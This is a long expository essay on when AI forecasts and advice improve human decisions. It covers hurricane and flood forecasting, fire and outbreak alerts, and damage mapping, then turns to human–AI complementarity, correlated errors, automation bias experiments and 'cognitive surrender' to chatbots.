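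That hurricane, Isaias, is the clearest case of AI changing an official warning. Three days before landfall, the European and American physics-based models pointed to Louisiana or Mississippi, while DeepMind's pointed to Florida. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the NHC matched its forecasts to DeepMind's from the first advisory, before the storm had a name. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2 hurricane, as that first advisory had predicted.

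So the advice differed from the older models' forecasts, arrived in time, and persuaded the people responsible. A forecast for Louisiana would probably have sent early preparations to the wrong state. The storm killed at least four people, according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026), and nobody can know how many more would have died with less notice.

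The specialists departed from DeepMind's model in some of their forecasts. Infobae reports that the official intensity forecasts for Isaias were 20 to 40 per cent more accurate than the model's, and that the model had done poorly at predicting the track of another storm, Simon, in the Pacific.

### River floods

Most of the world's rivers have no gauge, so forecasters there have no record of past flows. In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, Nearing and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict flow from weather forecasts and facts about the terrain. They trained it on rivers with gauges and tested it on rivers whose records they had held back. Its forecasts of extreme floods up to five days ahead were about as reliable as the same-day estimates of the leading global physics-based system, or more reliable.

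Most of the team worked at Google, which runs the model, but *Nature* published the paper after peer review. Villages on ungauged rivers often had no warning at all before, so a mediocre forecast could help more there than an excellent one in Florida. The test measured river flow but not whether anyone moved their family or cattle.

### Detecting fires and outbreaks early

To detect fires early, California's state fire service, Cal Fire, began testing software in 2023 that scans images from more than 1,000 mountain cameras for smoke. It alerts a dispatch centre, where a person looks at the picture and decides whether to send crews. In the first two months it identified 77 fires before anyone called 911, according to TIME's *The Best Inventions of 2023*. That count leaves out false alarms and missed fires, so it isn't a detection rate. But the alerts did change what people did. Reuters described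 a fire that started at 3 a.m. in a remote forest near San Diego. The software alerted a fire captain, who sent about 60 firefighters, and they put it out within 45 minutes.

The best-known outbreak alert came only about half an hour before a more detailed one written by a person. On 30 December 2019, HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital that scans news and social media, flagged unexplained pneumonia cases in the Chinese city of Wuhan and rated their seriousness at three out of five. The Associated Press reported in February 2020 that Marjorie Pollack, an epidemiologist with the disease-reporting network ProMED, had read an email and begun writing the second alert four hours before HealthMap's went out.

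There is no good evidence that HealthMap's alert changed a government's decision. Taiwan began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers on 31 December, but it did so after a health official read about the cases on an online forum. Most governments waited much longer. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021), in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic*, concluded that many countries chose to wait and see through February, after the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency on 30 January. Getting an alert half an hour or even a week earlier makes little difference if a government then waits a month to act.

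A signal might have helped more if it had come before doctors noticed anything, for example from a rise in sales of fever medicine. But ordinary winter flu also raises those sales, and a system sensitive enough to catch the first dozen cases of a new disease would produce many false alarms.

### Assessing damage and allocating aid

Software can compare satellite images taken before and after a disaster and label the buildings that look damaged. Relief agencies use the resulting map to decide where to send people first. Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid building damage assessment workflow*, tried this with the American Red Cross after a tornado struck Rolling Fork, Mississippi. People labelled some examples from the new images, the model learned from them, and the process took under two hours per image. Checks on the ground showed that the model found 80 per cent of the damaged buildings,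 and that 86 per cent of the buildings it flagged were damaged.

In a town with 100 damaged buildings, that means the map would correctly flag 80, miss 20 and wrongly flag 13 undamaged ones. This is accurate enough for choosing which neighbourhood to visit first, but not for deciding who gets compensation. The map may also be less accurate after a flood than after a tornado, because a satellite can see torn-off roofs, but a flood can wreck a house and leave its roof untouched. The test measured the map's accuracy and did not measure whether help arrived sooner.

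During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send cash to its poorest citizens but had no register of who they were. Researchers trained a machine learning model to estimate poverty from mobile phone records, such as how often people called and how much data they used, and the charity GiveDirectly paid for transfers to people the model selected. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken et al., 2022) found that this wrongly excluded 4 to 21 per cent fewer poor people than the government's other options, which picked recipients by region, but 9 to 35 per cent more than a complete register of households would have. The model was worth using because Togo had no such register, and a country that has one should use that instead.

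### When the warning fails to reach people

On 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency issued its highest warning for heavy rain in the province of Valencia at 7.36 in the morning. The University of Valencia had called off its classes because of the forecasts, but the regional government didn't send an alert to people's phones until 8.11 in the evening. By then water had been pouring through the suburbs for hours, and people had drowned in their cars and in underground garages. The floods killed more than 220 people.

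The weather warning was for rain and did not identify which streets would flood. Spanish politicians and courts have argued over who knew what about the rivers that afternoon. A better river forecast might have made the danger harder to ignore. But the region already had more than 12 hours of warning that it did not pass on by phone, and it could have failed to pass on an extra day's warning from an AI model too.

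A forecast saves lives only if officials issue a warning, people receive it, and those people believe it and have somewhere to go. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people live in a flood zone. A timely warning has a 70 per cent chance of going out, it reaches 80 per cent of residents, and half of those it reaches leave. On average, 2,800 people get out. If a better model raises the chance of a timely warning to 90 per cent, 3,600 get out. If the model stays the same but 70 per cent of those warned leave, 3,920 get out. A government with a fixed budget faces this sort of choice, and it may get more people out by spending on buses and sirens than on a better model.

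One remedy is to decide in advance what a forecast will trigger. Before the 2020 floods in Bangladesh, the World Food Programme had agreed to send cash to poor households once forecasts passed a set threshold. *Anticipatory cash transfers in climate disaster response* (Pople et al., 2021) found that households that received the money were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. The forecasts did not need AI, but a better forecast made with AI could be used in the same arrangement.

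### Learning how far to trust a forecast

The NHC came to rely on DeepMind's model gradually. Norcross (2026) recounts in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that Google first let forecasters run the model on past storms. They then watched it through the 2025 season, and by October they trusted it enough to predict that Hurricane Melissa, then a Category 1 storm, would reach Category 5, which it did. By the time Isaias formed, they had more than a year of scored forecasts to draw on.

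The forecast cone on hurricane maps also gives the public a measure of the National Hurricane Center's (NHC) past accuracy. The cone is formed from circles sized to contain two-thirds of the NHC's forecast errors from the past five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the circle for three days ahead has a radius of 95 nautical miles. The NHC uses five years of errors because one season can be unusually easy or hard to forecast, and DeepMind's record is still short by that standard.

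No agency can build a long record of how well a system detects catastrophes that almost never happen. If a system misses a proportion *p* of events, the chance that it catches *n* independent events in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose the system has caught every event so far, and the agency rules out any miss rate that would produce a perfect record less than 5 per cent of the time. After 100 events, the agency can rule out miss rates above 3 per cent. After six, roughly the number of respiratory pandemics since 1918, it can rule out only rates above 39 per cent. Warning systems for nuclear attack have never had a real missile attack to detect.

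Unprecedented events pose a further problem for learned models, which have no examples of them to learn from. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that the leading physics-based model beat several AI models on record heat, cold and wind, even though the AI models often did better in ordinary conditions. A learned model can sometimes forecast a very extreme storm correctly, as happened with Hurricane Melissa. But forecasters who have come to trust a model on ordinary storms still don't know whether to trust it on a record-breaking one.

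## When does a person with AI decide better than either alone?

A human–AI team achieves complementarity when it does better than either member alone. The National Hurricane Center's three-day track forecasts for the Atlantic did not meet this standard in 2025, when DeepMind's model was more accurate. Doing better than people who work without AI is a weaker standard. A person can meet it by always following a system more accurate than they are, but as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, it is then unclear why a person should be involved at all.

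A person and an AI system can decide better together than either alone, which is called complementarity, only if they make mistakes on different cases. Otherwise neither can correct the other. When they disagree, someone must also be able to tell which of them to believe.

There is reason to expect people and AI to make different mistakes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI capabilities as "jagged", meaning that leading systems do some difficult tasks well but fail at easier ones, such as counting the objects in an image. It is harder to know whether to believe the person or the AI when they disagree.

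### How often the analyst must pick the right side

Suppose an AI system and an analyst each classify 100 vehicles in images as missile launchers or not. The AI is right 90 per cent of the time and the analyst 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. On average, both are right about 72 vehicles and both are wrong about 2. Their answers differ on the other 26, where the AI is right 18 times and the analyst 8 times.

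If the team accepts every answer the two agree on, its score depends on how it settles those 26 disputes. An analyst who always defers to the AI gets 90 vehicles right. To beat that, she must pick the right side in more than 18 of the 26 disputes (69 per cent). If she tosses a coin for each one, the team gets about 85 right, which is more than she gets alone but fewer than the AI gets alone. If she always picks correctly, the team gets 98 right.

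For an AI system that is right with probability *a* and a person who is right with probability *h*, the share of disputes she must get right is:

*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

Raising the AI's accuracy to 97 per cent increases the share of disputes in which it is right to 89 per cent. An analyst who picks the right side in 80 per cent of disputes would raise the first system's accuracy from 90 to about 93 per cent, but lower the second's from 97 to 95. The second team would still be more accurate than the first, but less accurate than its AI alone.

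### When both make the same mistake

Correlated errors are mistakes that two judges tend to make on the same cases, so one does not catch the other's. A good decoy or a blurred image could mislead both the AI and the analyst. In the table, their accuracies stay at 90 and 80 per cent, and only how often they are wrong together changes.

| Vehicles in 100 that both get wrong | Correlation of errors | Disputes | Share the analyst must get right to match the AI | Best possible team score |
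| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 26 | 69% | 98 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 18 | 78% | 94 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 14 | 86% | 92 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 10 | 100% | 90 |

In the last row the analyst catches nothing, because she is also wrong every time the AI is.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The majority answer of three people was right 62.5 per cent of the time, and a language model's answer was right 65.3 per cent of the time. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78 per cent. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, which in the launcher example would put the bar at about 81 per cent.

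AI help can also make errors more correlated. When people saw the model's top three candidate answers, their accuracy on questions the model had got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. Their overall accuracy barely changed, so a test that measured only the average would have missed this. (The comparison was observational, so the help may not explain all of the fall.)

A second AI model is usually a poorer check than a person because models tend to make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models overlap more. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically between human forecasters' errors.

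Byun and Wilder's *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of people and GPT-5 on ForecastBench questions, but only 0.22 when both predicted the results of social science experiments. A high correlation may partly reflect how unpredictable the events were. If two forecasters give every event a 50 per cent chance, both are 50 points too low whenever an event happens and 50 too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors are perfectly correlated even if they forecast independently.

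An analyst can also become overconfident when she and an AI system rely on the same evidence. Suppose she thinks an attack is as likely as not, then reads an intercepted message that is four times more likely to exist if an attack is coming than if one is not. She should now put the chance at 80 per cent. An AI system that has read the same message also reports 80 per cent. If she treats its estimate as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 94 per cent, although she has learned nothing new.

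In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) use the term correlation neglect for a person's failure to account for the overlap between AI advice and what she already knows. In their model, weak advice that overlaps substantially with her knowledge then makes her decisions worse, even though the advice is informative. Radiologists in one experiment neglected the overlap and also gave AI predictions too little weight, according to the summary in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026).

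### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23), the same pattern the coin-tossing analyst would produce.

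In decision tasks, where participants chose from fixed options, teams did worse than their better member alone (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text, they did better (*g* = 0.19). There were only 34 results for creation tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Drafting courses of action resembles a creation task and choosing one is a decision task, so AI may help a staff draft options more than it helps the commander choose.

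Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. Teams beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when it was better (*g* = −0.54). One research group found both patterns using the same set-up for several tasks. At identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the team 90. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the team 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

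Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, covering 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As in the earlier analysis, teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The margin of error around −0.35 overlaps with that of the earlier estimate, −0.23, so this doesn't show that teams have got worse. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 at each stage, so the new figures are less reliable than the size of the analysis suggests.

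Some teams can succeed even when the average team does not. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven medical studies in which clinicians gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then decided. In three of the seven, the team did better than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. In the most successful of the larger studies, endoscopists judged videos of bowel lesions. When they and the AI disagreed, their final answer was right 69 per cent of the time, and it needed to be right 58 per cent of the time for the team to do better than both. The team scored 80 per cent, against 77 for the endoscopists alone and 73 for the AI. Radiologists reading knee scans were right in only 49 per cent of disagreements and needed at least 56.

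In all four failures, clinicians seem to have deferred to the AI too little, perhaps because they had already committed themselves to an answer. Those who started with a wrong answer usually kept it after seeing the right one. In the knee study, the radiologists kept their own answer in 440 of 507 disagreements with the AI, and were wrong in 238 of those. Campagner and colleagues, who reported these counts, instead attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it.

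### Weighing judgements by confidence

One way to settle a disagreement between a person and an AI is to consider how confident each is. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal method for this. The method can be simplified to a choice between two answers that are equally likely at the start, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher or a lorry.

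Let *x*ₕ be the strength of the person's evidence and *x*ₘ the strength of the machine's, with positive numbers favouring "launcher" and negative ones "lorry". Let *a*ₕ and *a*ₘ measure how well each separates launchers from lorries, relative to its random error, and let *ρ* be the correlation between those random errors. The best rule is to answer "launcher" if this score is above zero:

(*a*ₕ − *ρa*ₘ) × *x*ₕ + (*a*ₘ − *ρa*ₕ) × *x*ₘ

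If the analyst is right 80 per cent of the time and the AI 90 per cent, *a*ₕ is 0.84 and *a*ₘ is 1.28. Suppose the analyst has strong evidence for a launcher (2) and the AI has weaker evidence for a lorry (−1). If their errors are independent, the score is 0.84 × 2 − 1.28 × 1, or 0.40, so the answer is "launcher": the analyst is less accurate than the AI, but she is surer in this case. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the weights become 0.33 and 0.94, the score falls to −0.29, and the answer changes to "lorry".

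A team that used this rule on every case would be right about 94 per cent of the time if the analyst's and the AI's errors were independent, but only 91 per cent if those errors had a correlation of 0.4. At a correlation of about 0.66, the analyst's weight falls to zero and the team does no better than the AI alone.

Steyvers and colleagues tested the full method on distorted photographs, which 145 people and five image-recognition models sorted into 16 categories. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a model, and about 0.7 between two people or two models. On the most distorted photographs, combining the answers alone gave 64 per cent accuracy, and adding both sides' confidence raised it to 72 per cent. But pairing a person with a model beat pairing two people or two models only when the person and the model were about equally accurate.

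An AI's confidence helps only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people worked with AI systems that were all 66 per cent accurate. More people did better with the AI than either did alone when the AI's confidence more clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Separate judgements and divided tasks

An institution can also avoid asking people to judge AI advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied an arrangement in which a person and an AI system answer separately and, if they disagree, a second person who has seen no AI advice breaks the tie. They simulated it using more than 41,000 past human decisions from ten datasets. In all ten, it beat the usual arrangement, in which one person decides after receiving AI advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. But it needed a second person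 in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, and a busy headquarters might not be able to spare one.

The tiebreaker sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the disputes where the AI was right. People who received correct AI advice that contradicted them adopted it only 34 per cent of the time. But they also rejected wrong advice 80 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the tiebreaker. Using the tiebreaker was therefore more accurate on average but worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

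Another option is to divide the cases or tasks in advance. Suppose that 80 of every 100 images are taken in clear weather and 20 in snow. The AI gets 98 per cent of the clear-weather images and 58 per cent of the snow images right, which gives its overall accuracy of 90 per cent, while the analyst gets 80 per cent of each right. If the AI handles clear weather and she handles snow, the team gets about 94 per cent right. She looks at only a fifth of the images and has no disagreements with the AI to settle. The drawback is that nobody checks the AI's clear-weather answers.

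This works only if the institution knows in advance where each member is better. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) argues that reliable collaboration needs either independent estimates or learned knowledge of how the two members behave together. Snow is an easy dividing line because anyone can see it, but the AI's own confidence is less dependable. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), dividing a fact-checking task by confidence gave better results than people or AI alone. But when Shi and colleagues tried similar methods on eight datasets, even the best ones averaged 0.3 points below the person or the AI, whichever did better alone.

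There is little direct evidence on dividing tasks between people and AI. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned subtasks in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. The 2026 analysis found that teams with some division of labour did better relative to whichever member, human or AI, performed better alone, but those experiments may have differed in other ways.

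### From the laboratory to security work

Advocates of wider use can fairly object that comparing the team with its better member alone is often wrong. If law or policy requires a person to authorise a strike, the AI can't decide alone, and the choice is between people with AI and people without it. In both meta-analyses, people with AI did better on average than people without it. An agency may also not know whether the person or the AI is better, whereas researchers find out when they mark the answers.

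In security work, those answers may come late or never. Suppose an analyst picks the right side in 80 per cent of disputes, and her agency wants to check that she exceeds the 69 per cent threshold. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 130 disputes with known answers, which would take about 500 cases to produce. It might get the answers for vehicles by sending drones back to look. Answers would be harder to get for people it killed on suspicion of being combatants, or for suspects it dismissed without investigating.

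Byun and Wilder show why this matters even for a perfectly rational officer. If she knows exactly how good the AI is, almost any new information in its advice can help her. If she doesn't know, she can be sure of benefiting only under stricter conditions. She will benefit if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors don't tend to go the same way as hers. If they do, the AI must be better, or she must be worse, for her to gain from listening to it. Officers will often not know how good the AI is, because checking whether forecasts were right is much harder than asking for them.

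Opponents also adapt, unlike hotel reviews and knee scans. Suppose an enemy discovers a decoy that cuts the AI's accuracy from 90 to 30 per cent but the analyst's only from 80 to 70, because she notices the lack of tyre tracks. If the enemy uses it in one case in five, the AI and the analyst are each right 78 per cent of the time, and a rule that favours the AI when they disagree is no longer justified. This is a reason to keep a person involved even when the AI has a better record, provided that the same decoy doesn't fool both.

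Many experiments also used crowdworkers rather than trained analysts. In the 2026 analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. Trained analysts may be better at spotting bad advice, but they may also have less time to do so.

### Rare and costly errors

Average accuracy counts every mistake equally, but hitting a civilian lorry can be much worse than letting a launcher escape. A human check may therefore be worth keeping even if it lowers average accuracy.

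Campagner and colleagues analyse a rule under which a positive answer needs both members of a team to agree. Suppose there are 1,000 vehicles, half of them launchers and half civilian lorries. The AI classifies 90 per cent of each kind correctly, the analyst 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. A force that acted on the AI alone would strike 50 lorries and miss 50 launchers. If it fired only when both identified a vehicle as a launcher, it would strike 10 lorries and miss 140 launchers. Accuracy would fall from 90 to 85 per cent, but the check would be worth having if striking a lorry were more than 2.25 times as bad as missing a launcher. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, the force would strike 34 lorries and miss 116 launchers, and the check would be worth having if striking a lorry were more than about four times as bad.

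For an evacuation, it may be better to use the opposite rule and act on an alarm from either the person or the AI. If half of 1,000 possible attacks were real, the same independent pair would miss 10 attacks, compared with 50 for the AI alone, but would raise 140 false alarms instead of 50.

Some evidence from practice suggests that people are useful for catching dangerous omissions by AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined the clinical use of software for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Follow-up scans were more likely to support radiologists who diagnosed a clot the AI had missed than those who dismissed one it had reported.

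Laboratory averages provide almost no evidence about the rarest disasters. An experiment with 500 decisions will probably not include a mistake that an AI system makes once in 10,000, so it can't show whether people would catch one. The best available evidence is how often people catch ordinary AI errors, which depends heavily on how they and the AI work together, as Berger's and Shi's results show. People may also stop looking for errors they hardly ever see.

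People can also cause catastrophes. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner that their combat system had correctly identified. The case for a human check is therefore strongest when the person can stop a strike that the AI recommends but can't order one that it advises against. That rule would have prevented the crew from firing on the airliner, but it would also have prevented them from defending the ship against an attacking jet that the system had mistaken for an airliner.

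## How do people trust AI advice too much or too little?

In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that measured how often people miss a computer's mistakes, even with perfectly reliable evidence in front of them.

### Missed events and false instructions

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each completed eight short flights on a simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

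The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of those six, while students without it missed only 3 per cent, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). These misses were errors of omission. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 65 per cent of the time, which was an error of commission.

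The students underestimated the aid but still failed to check it. On average, they guessed that it announced 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent.

Even so, the students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer on the 12 where it was silent or wrong. The aid was therefore worth having unless the errors it caused were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as those it prevented. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review that focuses on healthcare, similarly reports that most research finds decision aids improve performance overall, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors that come with them.

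Trained pilots made the same kind of mistake. In simulated flights, an alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire they could check, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, Aviation Today reports. They later said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. Asking officers whether they would double-check an AI system is therefore a poor way to find out whether they do.

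Skitka and her colleagues suggested several causes: people avoid mental effort, try less hard when they share a task, and may treat a computer as an authority. Students who felt the aid had taken responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. In a later experiment with 144 students, pairs made as many errors as people working alone, though the co-pilot in each pair also had arithmetic to do.

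Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it implies a single cause and can lead institutions to choose the wrong remedy. An officer may miss a launcher because she trusts the software too much or because she has six other screens to watch, and telling her to be more sceptical would do little to fix the second problem.

### Why people check reliable systems less

Making a system more reliable can make its users less critical. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed earlier experiments. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of the review, people made more errors from automation bias with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

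It is partly reasonable to check a system less as it becomes more accurate, because checking takes time and helps only when it finds a mistake. Suppose a system labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 100 wrong. An analyst checks 80 per cent of the labels at random and catches every mistake among them, so 20 wrong labels reach the commander. With a better system that gets only 20 wrong, she checks just 10 per cent, and 18 wrong labels reach the commander. She does 700 fewer checks, which may be worthwhile, but the commander's information is barely more accurate than before.

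Her habits become dangerous if she keeps them when conditions change. If the enemy adopts new camouflage and the better system gets 100 labels wrong, she will let through 90 of those errors, compared with 20 if she had been using the worse system.

In an experiment described in the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists became much less accurate when they received wrong suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. They rated 50 mammograms. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent and very experienced readers' from 82 to 46 per cent, so expertise gave only partial protection. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the experiment measured how doctors respond to supposed AI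 advice, not how accurate they are with any product in use.

It also matters how hard the advice is to check. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias not only in people doing several tasks at once but also in people with a single task, typically a diagnosis that was difficult to verify. They link the bias to mental load. An analyst can compare a label with a clear photograph in seconds, but checking an AI summary of 300 intercepted messages may mean reading all 300. However, few of the studies Lyell and Coiera reviewed reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how many of the errors people would have made anyway.

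### A little knowledge of AI

Most of this research involved aviation or medicine, but *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a military task. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

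Horowitz and Kahn also measured how much each person knew about AI, how familiar they were with it and how much experience they had of using it. On every measure, people in the middle were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice:

| Measure | Chance of changing the answer at the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
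| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn explain the curve as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their account, novices distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and those who know the most come closest to trusting it the right amount.

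The curve alone cannot establish this, because changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, and the percentages combine both cases. The most knowledgeable people may have changed their answers less often because they had better judgement or because they were more stubborn. Another result supports the first explanation. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI were more often right to change their answers in response to AI advice, with accuracy rising from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

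The right-hand end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. Background in AI and the other factors in the statistical model together explained very little of why some people changed their answers and others did not. An army would be unwise to use a quiz about AI to decide which officers to trust with AI.

Practice scores had a clearer effect. People who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got them all right. It makes sense for people who are bad at a task to take more advice. People with below-average trust in AI paid little attention to whether the researchers described the algorithm as fully tested.

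### West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant judged ten aircraft by the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. The main comparison uses the easier trials with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against a guide.

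| Result | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages in the second row understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals also appear to include trials with correct advice. Kahn and colleagues estimate that, in trials with wrong advice, cadets followed it 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. By both measures, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to be misled.

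Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups were far more prone to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, but this finding is much less secure. They say they kept only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. Random advice on a two-way choice should do that in only about half of trials, yet the cadets' total in the table almost exactly matches the 520 or so easy trials with AI advice that the design would produce. About 260 of those would have had correct advice, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned it down nearly nine times out of ten. The count more likely includes many trials in which cadets already had the right answer and kept it. If so, the 45 per cent figure does not measure algorithm aversion, and the study cannot show which mistake is more common.

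The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is better supported, but the reason for it is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may help, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's. The adjusted comparison takes practice scores into account, but five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill.

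Cadets also responded more than the public to how the adviser was described. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described it as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in training. The public hardly distinguished between the two. The "tested" adviser was no more accurate, because the researchers had set the accuracy at random under both descriptions, so the cadets' response only looked like calibrated reliance. An officer who responds sensibly to claims about testing can still go wrong if the claims are false.

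The cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from the algorithm (6.5 per cent) as after advice from the human analyst (6.1 per cent). Some of the apparent automation bias in the study may therefore be a general willingness to take advice.

The experiment tested only errors of commission, since nobody had the chance to miss something the AI had failed to flag. The advice was a simple answer labeled with its source, whereas a real targeting system might show a ranked list, a map and a written summary. Unlike the cadets, a serving officer may have been awake for 20 hours and will have to live with the result. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so some of the gap between them and the cadets may reflect the three years between the surveys. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

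### Cognitive surrender

People can let a chatbot do the reasoning as well as supply the answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading part of a task, such as using a calculator while still thinking through the problem.

Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, ran three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick, wrong answer. For example, a radio and its battery cost £110 together, and the radio costs £100 more than the battery. Many people first think the battery costs £10, but it costs £5.

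In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

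People without the chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71 per cent when it was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. The fall from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure of the harm than the 80 per cent who followed wrong answers, because those answers were ones that people find tempting anyway, and some would have made the same mistake alone.

Access to a chatbot that was wrong about half the time still raised people's average accuracy slightly, to about 51 per cent. If people's behaviour stayed the same, access would raise average accuracy whenever the chatbot was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. But access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 per cent, more than twice the gain in accuracy. Their confidence did not fall significantly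 when they had received more wrong answers. A staff officer's stated confidence may therefore be less useful to a commander if the officer has used a chatbot.

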